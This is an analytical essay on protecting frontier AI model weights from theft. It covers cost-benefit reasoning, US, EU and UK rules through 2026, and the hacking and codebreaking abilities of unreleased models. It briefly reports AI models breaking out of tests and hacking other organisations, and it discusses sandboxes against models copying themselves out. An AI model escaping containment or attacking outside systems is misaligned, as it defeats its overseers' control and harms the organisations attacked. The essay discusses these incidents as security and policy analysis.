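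Some newer results are weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a procedure using either the company's Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant and included a significant outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit.

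### From proving danger to failing to rule it out

Whether an inconclusive trial leads to a security upgrade depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that upgrades only once someone has proved a model dangerous will leave its security as it is, while one that has to rule the danger out will upgrade.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The table applies both rules to the two 2026 trials and to an invented larger trial, treating each result as if it measured the danger directly.

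| Trial | 95% range | Upgrade only if danger is proved | Upgrade unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 2.63 to 6.87 times | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | 0.74 to 2.62 times | No change | Upgrade |
| Invented larger trial | 0.8 to 1.5 times | No change | No change |

A trial must be very large to rule out a danger when few participants complete the tasks. If models made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded either way, as in the internet group of Hong and colleagues, a trial would need roughly 900 people to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate, by a standard approximation. That is about six times as many as in their study, where each person took part for eight weeks. Developers would probably have released newer models before the results of such a trial came out. Anthropic expected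 this difficulty and warned in its policy of a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk.

OpenAI reached a similar position two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, which it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

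Anthropic listed the attackers that its ASL-3 weight security was meant to stop, whereas OpenAI named none in its High standard. Outsiders could therefore check whether the protection was designed for the right attackers only in Anthropic's case.

Putting the burden of proof on those who say a model is safe has drawbacks. A company may pay for protection that the model never needed, and researchers may have to work more slowly. It also doesn't remove the incentive to test badly. If testers don't draw out the model's full ability, they will get a low score and wrongly conclude that it is safe. To prevent this, Anthropic required staff to test a model as a realistic attacker would.

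### When an upgrade is worth its cost

One way to decide how much doubt is enough is to compare the expected benefit of stronger security with its cost. A developer should upgrade if

p × Δq × H > C

where p is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, Δq is the reduction in the chance of theft, H is the expected harm if someone steals a model with that ability, and C is the cost of the upgrade. H should count only the harm that theft adds to what an attacker could already do with public models.

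Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and an upgrade would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. Suppose also that a theft has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that does $200 billion of damage, so H is $2 billion. The expected benefit is 0.20 × 0.06 × $2 billion, or $24 million a year. If the upgrade costs $20 million a year, it is just worth it. The same is true at any p above 17%, so the company can justify the upgrade even if it thinks the model probably isn't dangerous.

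The next table varies one term at a time. All the ranges are invented, but their widths roughly reflect how much evidence there is for each term.

| Term | Starting value | Range | Yearly benefit over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the ability is present | 20% | 5% to 50% | $6 million to $60 million |
| Δq, cut in the chance of theft | 6 points | 2 to 8 points | $8 million to $32 million |
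| H, harm after a theft | $2 billion | $20 million to $20 billion | $0.24 million to $240 million |
| C, cost of the upgrade | $20 million | $10 million to $40 million | $24 million throughout |

The harm, H, is the least known term. A company can work out most of C from its own budget, although lost research time is harder to price. Security experts can estimate Δq, and tests give some evidence about p, but there is hardly any record from which to estimate H. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years. Only 36 used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those attacks was zero. These figures suggest that such attacks are difficult, but they can't show how likely a far deadlier one would become if more people had expert help.

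This limits what better biological tests can achieve. If H is $20 billion, the upgrade is worthwhile at any p above 1.7%, and none of the trials so far could make a developer that confident its model is harmless, so it should upgrade without waiting for another. If H is only $20 million, the upgrade isn't worth its cost even if the model certainly has the ability. More testing of p affects the decision only when H is somewhere in between, so research into who might use a stolen model, and how, could be more useful than more exam questions.

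The rule also applies to the dispute over insiders. Leaving them out of the standard makes it easier to meet but reduces Δq. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much of the theft risk came from the excluded people, and Anthropic published no estimate of that.

Because security takes time to build, p should be the chance that the developer will have a dangerous model by the time the work is finished. Suppose the upgrade takes seven months, and the chance is 5% today but will be 20% by then. The developer would put the work off if it used today's 5%, which gives an expected benefit of $6 million, but it should begin now because the expected benefit at 20% is $24 million.

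## 2023–2025: Governments take up weight security

Under the company policies of 2023 to 2025, each developer set its own security requirement and judged its own compliance. Governments became involved in July 2023, first through voluntary promises from companies, then through a reporting requirement, and by 2025 through laws. Most of these laws require companies to publish a security plan. Only the European Union requires leading developers in general to reach a level of security, and it leaves much of the choice of level to them.

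### Promises and reports, 2023–2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

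The full text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), asked companies to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it, store the weights in an appropriately secure environment, and run an insider threat detection programme that matched the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. This standard ties security to the company's loss from a theft, which may be far less than society's. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then released, so they left out the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2, the best models in use at the time.

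Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept these promises. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The US government had introduced no general rules of that kind by December 2026, so the promises arguably still stand, though a company could claim that European and Californian law has replaced them.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the government who held the weights and what physical and cyber measures protected them. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). The order set the biological threshold a thousand times lower, treating biology as the more urgent hazard without waiting for a test of any model's abilities.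 Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Such a cluster would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so the government could have learned where a model of that size might be trained before anyone trained it.

The order set no minimum level of security, but it would have let officials compare developers' security and find the weakest, which outsiders could not do from published policies. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That January, Biden's Commerce Department had also placed the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

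Britain took a softer approach. Ahead of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) set out a range of practices but stressed that it was not mandating any of them. Eight of the practices concerned security, including screening staff according to their roles and making the board responsible for physical and personnel security. Another of the eight was being able to restore a system to a known safe state after an attack, which helps against tampering but does nothing about a stolen copy of the weights.

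The British paper recognised the timing problem and advised developers to assess risks before training as well as before release, and to leave a safety buffer below each threshold. It remains guidance with no legal force. Some of its ideas carried over into the Seoul summit commitments of May 2024, in which 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and again promised to protect unreleased weights.

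The US National Security Memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, gave the work to government agencies and placed no duty on AI companies. It made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority and told agencies to pass developers timely warnings. The warnings addressed a real gap, since a company can't plan well against spies it knows nothing about. Because the memorandum had grown out of Executive Order 14110, it fell under the review Trump began in January 2025 of actions taken under that order.

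### Europe's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet this duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

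A signatory must write a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop, including insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. The company must also consider the abilities it expects its models to gain, as well as those they already have. This comes closer to solving the timing problem than any other rule of the period, because a developer that forecasts a dangerous model has to plan for the thieves it would attract. But the Code also lets companies add protection in stages as their models improve, and a company could use this to put off the slow work.

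The list doesn't name states, so a company could leave them out by concluding that it doesn't expect them. The list does include insiders, but the Code doesn't specify how capable an insider the goal must cover. It therefore doesn't clearly settle whether a company may exclude sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic had done in its ASL-3 standard two months earlier.

An appendix lists measures that a company must adopt or replace with equally effective ones:

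- a registry of every device and place that holds a copy of the weights
- encryption whenever the weights are in storage or transit, with decryption only into memory that doesn't keep them
- checks at least every six months on which people and programs have access
- limits on how fast data can leave, and background checks on staff with access
- sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to stop a model copying itself out.

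Several of these match RAND's measures for SL2 and SL3. Confidential computing, which RAND placed at SL4, appears too, but only "as appropriate".

Before selling a model, the company must send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report on how its measures meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and what protection it intends to add. Six months' notice helps with new access controls but is too short for building a secure data centre. The company may never have to report on a model it only uses internally, although the security measures apply from the start of development.

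The Code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Companies therefore don't have to guard one that would be of little value to a thief. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task, and the exemption doesn't specify how to treat that case.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A package of amendments postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems without moving that date, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can now demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, withdraw a model from the market, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogue as the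 Commission's first choice. For weight security, the power to require better protection matters more than the power to withdraw a model, since a withdrawn model's weights are still on the company's servers.

The first test of these powers concerns attacks by AI agents, not theft of weights. In October 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their models had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. The requests covered security among other subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January.

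The legal dispute in that case could decide how much the Act protects model weights. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the Commission will have little power over a model's weights during the months when they are most valuable to a thief.

### American rules in 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and insider threats. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Like the 2024 memorandum, the plan instructed agencies and left companies free to decline their help. A further order in June 2026 extended the government's role, and the plan was still a statement of policy in December 2026.

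California went further with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and carry out a safety framework (CalMatters summary). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and the company must update it at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

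New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred it because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Those requirements would have let the state act against a company whose plan was honest but inadequate. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

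In the defence act for 2026, Congress also directed the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys and to put them into contracts. The standards must treat model weights as part of the system and cover theft and insider threats. They could become the strictest American requirements, since the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company that falls short. But they do not apply to a developer that does not sell to the Pentagon, and a contract might cover only the copy of the weights that the Pentagon uses.

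### Publishing a plan and reaching a level

| Instrument | What it asks about weights | Whom it binds | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Protect them like top trade secrets | Companies that volunteered | Nobody | Arguably still stand |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Report how they are protected | Developers above the computing threshold | Commerce Department | Rescinded January 2025 |
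| UK paper, 2023 | Consider a menu of practices | Nobody | Nobody | Guidance |
| National Security Memorandum, 2024 | Warn developers about foreign threats | US agencies | White House | Under review from January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Help developers protect them | US agencies | White House | Policy |
| EU AI Act and Code, 2025 | Set a security goal and meet it | Providers of the most capable models; the goal applies to signatories | AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
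| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish a plan and follow it | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Publish a plan and follow it | Large frontier developers | State authorities | In force from January 2027 |
| US defence act for 2026 | Meet Pentagon standards | Companies that sell it AI | Pentagon | Applies through contracts |

Requiring developers to publish their security plans makes their promises enforceable, which the White House commitments never were, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. California can penalise a developer for breaking its plan but not for writing a weak one, so a developer that plans to stop government hackers takes on more legal risk than one that plans to stop only amateurs.

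Publication also works less well for security than for most other safety measures, because a detailed security plan would help a thief. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may therefore redact their Californian frameworks to protect cybersecurity. Readers who see only general headings can't tell whether the protection is adequate. The EU avoids most of this problem by having companies send the regulator a report that they may redact only where national security law requires it. For example, OpenAI's public framework for both jurisdictions doesn't specify which attackers it defends against, but the AI Office should be able to find this in the company's confidential report.

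The penalties also differ in size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Suppose adequate security costs a company an extra $20 million a year. Avoiding a single Californian penalty would not justify that expense. In Europe, a company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, so the spending would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of that fine by at least 3.3 percentage points. This assumes that the regulator can recognise inadequate security.

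The laws also treat an actual theft differently. Under the Code, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory has five days to report a serious breach involving its model, including the exfiltration of weights, and must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the weights for months. Neither rule helps with a theft that nobody notices, a serious limit if most state operations go undetected.

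Testing whether a company's security measures would stop a state requires attackers with a state's skills, and neither the AI Office nor California's attorney general employs any. Much of the argument for a larger government role started from this problem.

### The case for involving intelligence services

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that leading companies were nowhere near able to protect their secrets from China, and that only a government had the experience and infrastructure to withstand a determined state. He wanted data centres with no outside connections, secured like military bases, intensively vetted researchers working in secure facilities, and constant attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA) to break in. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US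 government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI.

Aschenbrenner also argued that security helps safety. A country with a secure one-year lead could use some of that time to make a model safe. If a rival can steal the weights, the lead disappears and neither side can slow down without risking falling behind.

Jeffrey Ladish made a more detailed argument in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic and then ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. He guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, and that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. He doubted that market incentives would ever lead companies to reach SL5, because spending that much would put a company behind its rivals.

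He thought governments could also do things that companies can't. Companies test their security by hiring people to break in, but these testers can't legally plant spies or secretly tamper with a supplier's products, as an intelligence service might. Governments can provide armed guards and investigate job applicants in ways that employment law doesn't allow companies to. Having fewer developers would also give thieves fewer targets.

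But Ladish did not want to leave the whole problem to the government. Hackers had broken into the NSA and the FBI, and he believed that most of the best defenders worked at technology companies, which pay more and understand AI better. One of his examples supports this caution. China stole designs for the F-35 fighter through less secure contractors, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect those designs. He favoured a partnership, perhaps with the government securing the computing facilities, but admitted that he had no clear plan for it.

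In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave weight security a narrower purpose. They treated it as nonproliferation, like the control of nuclear material, meant to keep dangerous models from terrorists and small rogue states, an interest every major power shares. To restrain the major powers themselves, they relied on deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, with cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

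If this is right, developers may not need SL5 before they can build very capable models, because the main thieves they must stop are weaker than a great power. But a great power that stole the weights could then lose them to a criminal or a defector. Deterrence also depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time to act, and they might not if a decisive ability appeared within one training run. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed making data centres more transparent to rivals. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's wish to seal them off, though inspectors could in principle measure a site's chips and power use without access to the weights.

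### Objections and replies

Ladish himself feared a government monopoly over one of the most powerful technologies ever built, and pointed to well-documented abuses by governments. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in December 2024 against merging Western AI development into a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure whether it would even improve security, since a merged project could be better guarded but would also attract more determined thieves.

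If four companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 34%. A single project could have three times the risk of any one company, or 30%, and still have a slightly lower risk than the four combined. But it might hold a more advanced model, so a theft could do more harm. The worry about power is harder to answer, because better security doesn't stop the people who control the model from abusing it. Ladish proposed building ways to hold the government accountable, but he didn't describe them. It might be safer for the state to test companies' defences, vet their staff and share intelligence without owning or directing the models. That would provide much of the help Ladish wanted while leaving control divided.

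In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that a secret project would leave a small group to judge whether a very powerful system was safe, without the outside experts who might catch the group's mistakes. He also argued that the same group would be well placed to use the system to take power.

A developer can publish its test results and safety arguments while keeping the weights secure. The conflict between security and openness is sharper for researchers who need direct access to the model. The Code asks companies to give qualified evaluators, including outside ones, adequate access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and to take account of the security risk this creates, since each additional evaluator is a potential insider threat. A secure facility where outsiders can study the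 model without copying it would reduce the conflict, but someone has to build it before it is needed.

Strict security also slows work down. Hendrycks and colleagues listed balancing security and productivity among the problems with no purely technical solution. Ladish warned that government bureaucracy could especially hinder difficult technical work. Supporters of strict security replied that losing the weights would do more harm than the delay, and that preparing early would shorten the delay. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimated that most of the safety practices they recommended would take more than two years to prepare. The benefit of strict security may not justify the delay for a model that others will match with a free download within months.

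The remaining objection is that state involvement could make an international race worse. If a government puts AI development under military guard, its rivals may think it is building a weapon, which, by Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning, invites sabotage. Hadshar and Davidson likewise thought that a single Western project might intensify competition with China. Aschenbrenner answered that the race was already under way and that weak security made it more dangerous by removing any safe lead.

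Clymer and colleagues offered some evidence that weight security needn't divide rival countries. They included researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua universities and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as from Western organisations. They recommended that developers be able to stop highly resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves by the time AI could rapidly improve itself to catastrophic levels. They also wanted developers to tell their home governments about new catastrophic risks, including those from models in internal use, and suggested that governments might need new legal powers to respond quickly.

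They acknowledged that the spread of AI abilities could strengthen defenders and reduce concentrations of power, but still favoured caution until society had shown that it could withstand catastrophic attacks. These researchers did not speak for governments, and it is easier to agree that everyone should guard their weights than to agree to stop stealing them. Still, a government can help its companies reach that standard without taking over development, which would give its rivals more reason for alarm.

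## 2026: Sudden gains in hacking and codebreaking

Two developments in 2026 tested the rules that companies and governments had written over the previous three years. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than any it had released. In December, the public learned that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Most people could not use these models, which made the weights and the findings attractive targets for theft.

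### The jump in hacking ability

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's tests and risks, reports that the model can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and, in many cases, write working attacks on them with very little human help. It did this in major operating systems and web browsers. It also solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models.

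Two other tests allow a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce the flaw. In the Firefox test, it receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in version 147 of the browser and has to turn them into attacks. The next version of Firefox fixed the flaws. The Firefox results below come from *Firefox 147*, a summary of that part of the system card.

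| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | Reproducing the flaw at the first try | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | At least a partial attack | 15.2% | 84% |
| Firefox 147 without the two easiest flaws | At least a partial attack | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| Firefox 147 without the two easiest flaws | A full attack | About 0% | 4.4% |

The size of the jump depends on the test. On CyberGym, the new model roughly halved the failure rate, which looks like steady progress. On the Firefox test, its success rate was more than five times the earlier model's. But that 84% success rate overstates the danger to a real browser, because the test left out some of the browser's defences and the model achieved a full attack only 4.4% of the time without the two easiest flaws. Even a 4.4% success rate is a concern, because an attacker can try again.

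Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. The blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's security researchers, who called the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them, so a developer can't avoid the hazard by leaving hacking out of the training.

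General ability also rose faster than usual. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score and compares the score's recent rate of improvement with its earlier rate. With Mythos Preview, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two periods. The company attributed the gain to advances by human researchers. The estimate is rough because it relies on a handful of models, and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest one. Still, a security team that had planned from the earlier trend would have underestimated the model's general ability.

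The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. So further improvement was predictable, even if the size of this step was not. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. Over a 30-month security project, capabilities would grow 13-fold if they doubled every eight months and 181-fold if they doubled every four.

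### When Anthropic noticed and what it did

Anthropic saw signs early in training that the model would be very capable in general. For the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using the model widely on 24 February. Testing then revealed the leap in hacking, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after the internal release.

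Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, through Project Glasswing, and only for defensive work. Automated classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block requests, so that trusted defenders could work freely. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the aim was to find and patch flaws before users of next-generation models discovered them.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group got around the restriction and reached Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began, using access that Anthropic had given an outside contractor. A developer can at least shut off that kind of access once it finds out, but the incident shows that the security of a limited release depends on every partner and contractor involved.

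### The discoveries in cryptography

Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to compute in one direction and extremely hard to reverse. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) explained that people trust these methods mainly because decades of attempts to break them have failed. Future quantum computers could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published replacement methods known as post-quantum cryptography.

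AI companies announced two separate findings within a week, and many people confused them. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of two of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers quoted in ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) said the attack needed a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far from practical. Anthropic agreed that the attack had no practical consequences but said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in lattice cryptography.

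The other finding was more serious. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems already in use. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the move in a joint statement the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

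Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice research and did not affect the new standards.

There is good evidence that the discovery is real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. His agency had learned of it from the NSA, so his statement is not fully independent confirmation.

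Its severity is much less clear. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the US government had identified the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them completely. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

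The secrecy protects the finding, but it made the warning hard to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and rumours spread in the week of the announcements. The warning probably also helped rivals a little, because they learned from it that there was something to find.

In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. If they tightened security in response to the discoveries, the weights had weaker protection when the ability first appeared. The companies are keeping the dates secret, so outsiders can't work out how long the weaker protection lasted.

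Weight security alone would not protect a discovery like this. Sabin and Olson point out that any such method immediately becomes a prime target for foreign spies. The method may also fit in a short document. At the earlier example limit of 100 kilobytes per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take 116 days, but copying a 100-kilobyte document would take one second. The company has to limit who knows the finding as well as how fast data can leave. It still has to guard the weights, because a thief could use them to look for the same weakness and for others.

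### Whether any policy had named these hazards

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. It has four capability thresholds, for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It has none for hacking, although the 2023 version had suggested cyberattacks as a possible danger at ASL-4. Anthropic said in the system card that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from the policy.

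OpenAI, by contrast, had rated its models for hacking since 2023, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework includes a hacking threshold with a recommended security level.

Anthropic restricted the model despite the omission, but a company can reverse a voluntary decision at any time, and outsiders have no stated promise to hold it to. More importantly for theft, the table didn't tie hacking ability to a level of weight security. Mythos Preview had strong protection mainly because Anthropic couldn't confidently say whether the model had passed its first biological threshold, so it applied measures that it considered at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones. Those measures protected the hacking ability too. However, Anthropic had designed ASL-3 security to stop criminals and terrorists, and a model that can break into major operating systems would also interest states.

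It is harder to say which threshold codebreaking falls under. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, and its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. Cryptography would fit that description. If it counted, Anthropic would recommend that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4. But the threshold requires a model to dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and a single discovery might not show that. Anthropic's tests for the threshold also cover only AI research for now. OpenAI's hacking category could plausibly include codebreaking, since both can give an attacker access to protected systems. In the joint statement, neither company said whether the findings had crossed a threshold.

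Both companies were nevertheless testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which is how they found the weaknesses. Testing can cover more than a written policy does. But neither company had decided beforehand how well to guard a model that did well on those tests. A company can't list every hazard in advance, so it also needs a rule that doesn't depend on the list. For example, it could require stronger security for any model much more capable than those already public, and relax it only after testing for the particular dangers.

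### Why hacking ability raises the need for security twice

A model that is good at hacking is worth more to a thief, and thieves can use similar models to steal it more easily. Suppose two groups a year try to steal a company's weights and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft is about 10%. If the model's new abilities attract two more groups, and better tools raise each group's chance to 10%, that chance rises to 34%. Either change alone would raise it to about 19%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should consider the two effects together.

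Mythos Preview would have been valuable to a thief for more than hacking. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, though the company calculated that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress. A rival AI company with a stolen copy might have gained a similar advantage.

Better tools for attackers also change what a security level requires. RAND based its levels on what attackers could do in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that leading models may now rival some of the most sophisticated hacking groups. If a criminal gang can get such a model, a system that would have stopped the gang in 2024 might not stop it now. A company could then fall below SL3 even if it kept every measure on its SL3 list.

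According to the essay, the time between the discovery of a flaw and confirmation that someone can exploit it also fell, from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that takes a month to install an update was usually safe in 2022 but no longer is.

Developers have the advantage of getting the new model first, so they can use it to search their own systems for flaws. This may offset much of the danger from outside hackers if the company fixes those flaws before anyone else finds them. It helps less against an employee who already has access, and not at all against a compromised chip supplier that the model never examines.

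### The gap before release

For its first weeks or months, a frontier model usually runs only inside the company that built it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security is poorly matched to the most dangerous of these internal models. Some have no safeguards, because researchers need to study what a model can do without them. Researchers deliberately train others to behave badly, and some models have access to the systems that train and run new ones. Outsiders know very little about any of these models.

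The rules are often weakest while a model is used only inside the company. The EU's Code requires a company to report to the regulator only before it sells the model. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a published risk report must cover an internal model only if the company decides it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company must count any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The reports come out every three to six months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a company could start using a similar model and announce it between two reports.

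OpenAI's framework is stricter about this. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached a Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". But the essay notes that a dangerous internal model could still escape the rule. The company might never test it, particularly if it is a variant that only a few researchers use, or it might be more dangerous than any public model without clearly reaching Critical.

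The essay proposes that a company keep an inventory of all its internal models, check each one automatically, and give stronger security to any that are riskier than its best public model. It suggests that this security should at least withstand the standard operations of leading states, which is roughly SL4. It also says that the people who work under these restrictions should help design them, since companies are unlikely to adopt a plan that makes their researchers' jobs unbearable.

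As a defense against weight theft, the proposal makes the most sense for models more capable than public ones. Stealing a version without safeguards adds less risk than it seems to, because a thief can remove the ordinary version's refusals anyway. The missing safeguards matter more if an intruder can send the model questions but cannot copy its weights. A company with limited secure computing capacity should therefore usually reserve it for its most capable unreleased models and put tight access controls on the rest.

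### Whether catching up makes weight security pointless

A common objection to security requirements for model weights is that rivals will soon have the same abilities anyway. The Singapore Consensus put the leading open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI made a related point in defense of their cryptography research, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies found weaknesses within a few months, which supports the objection, at least for companies near the frontier.

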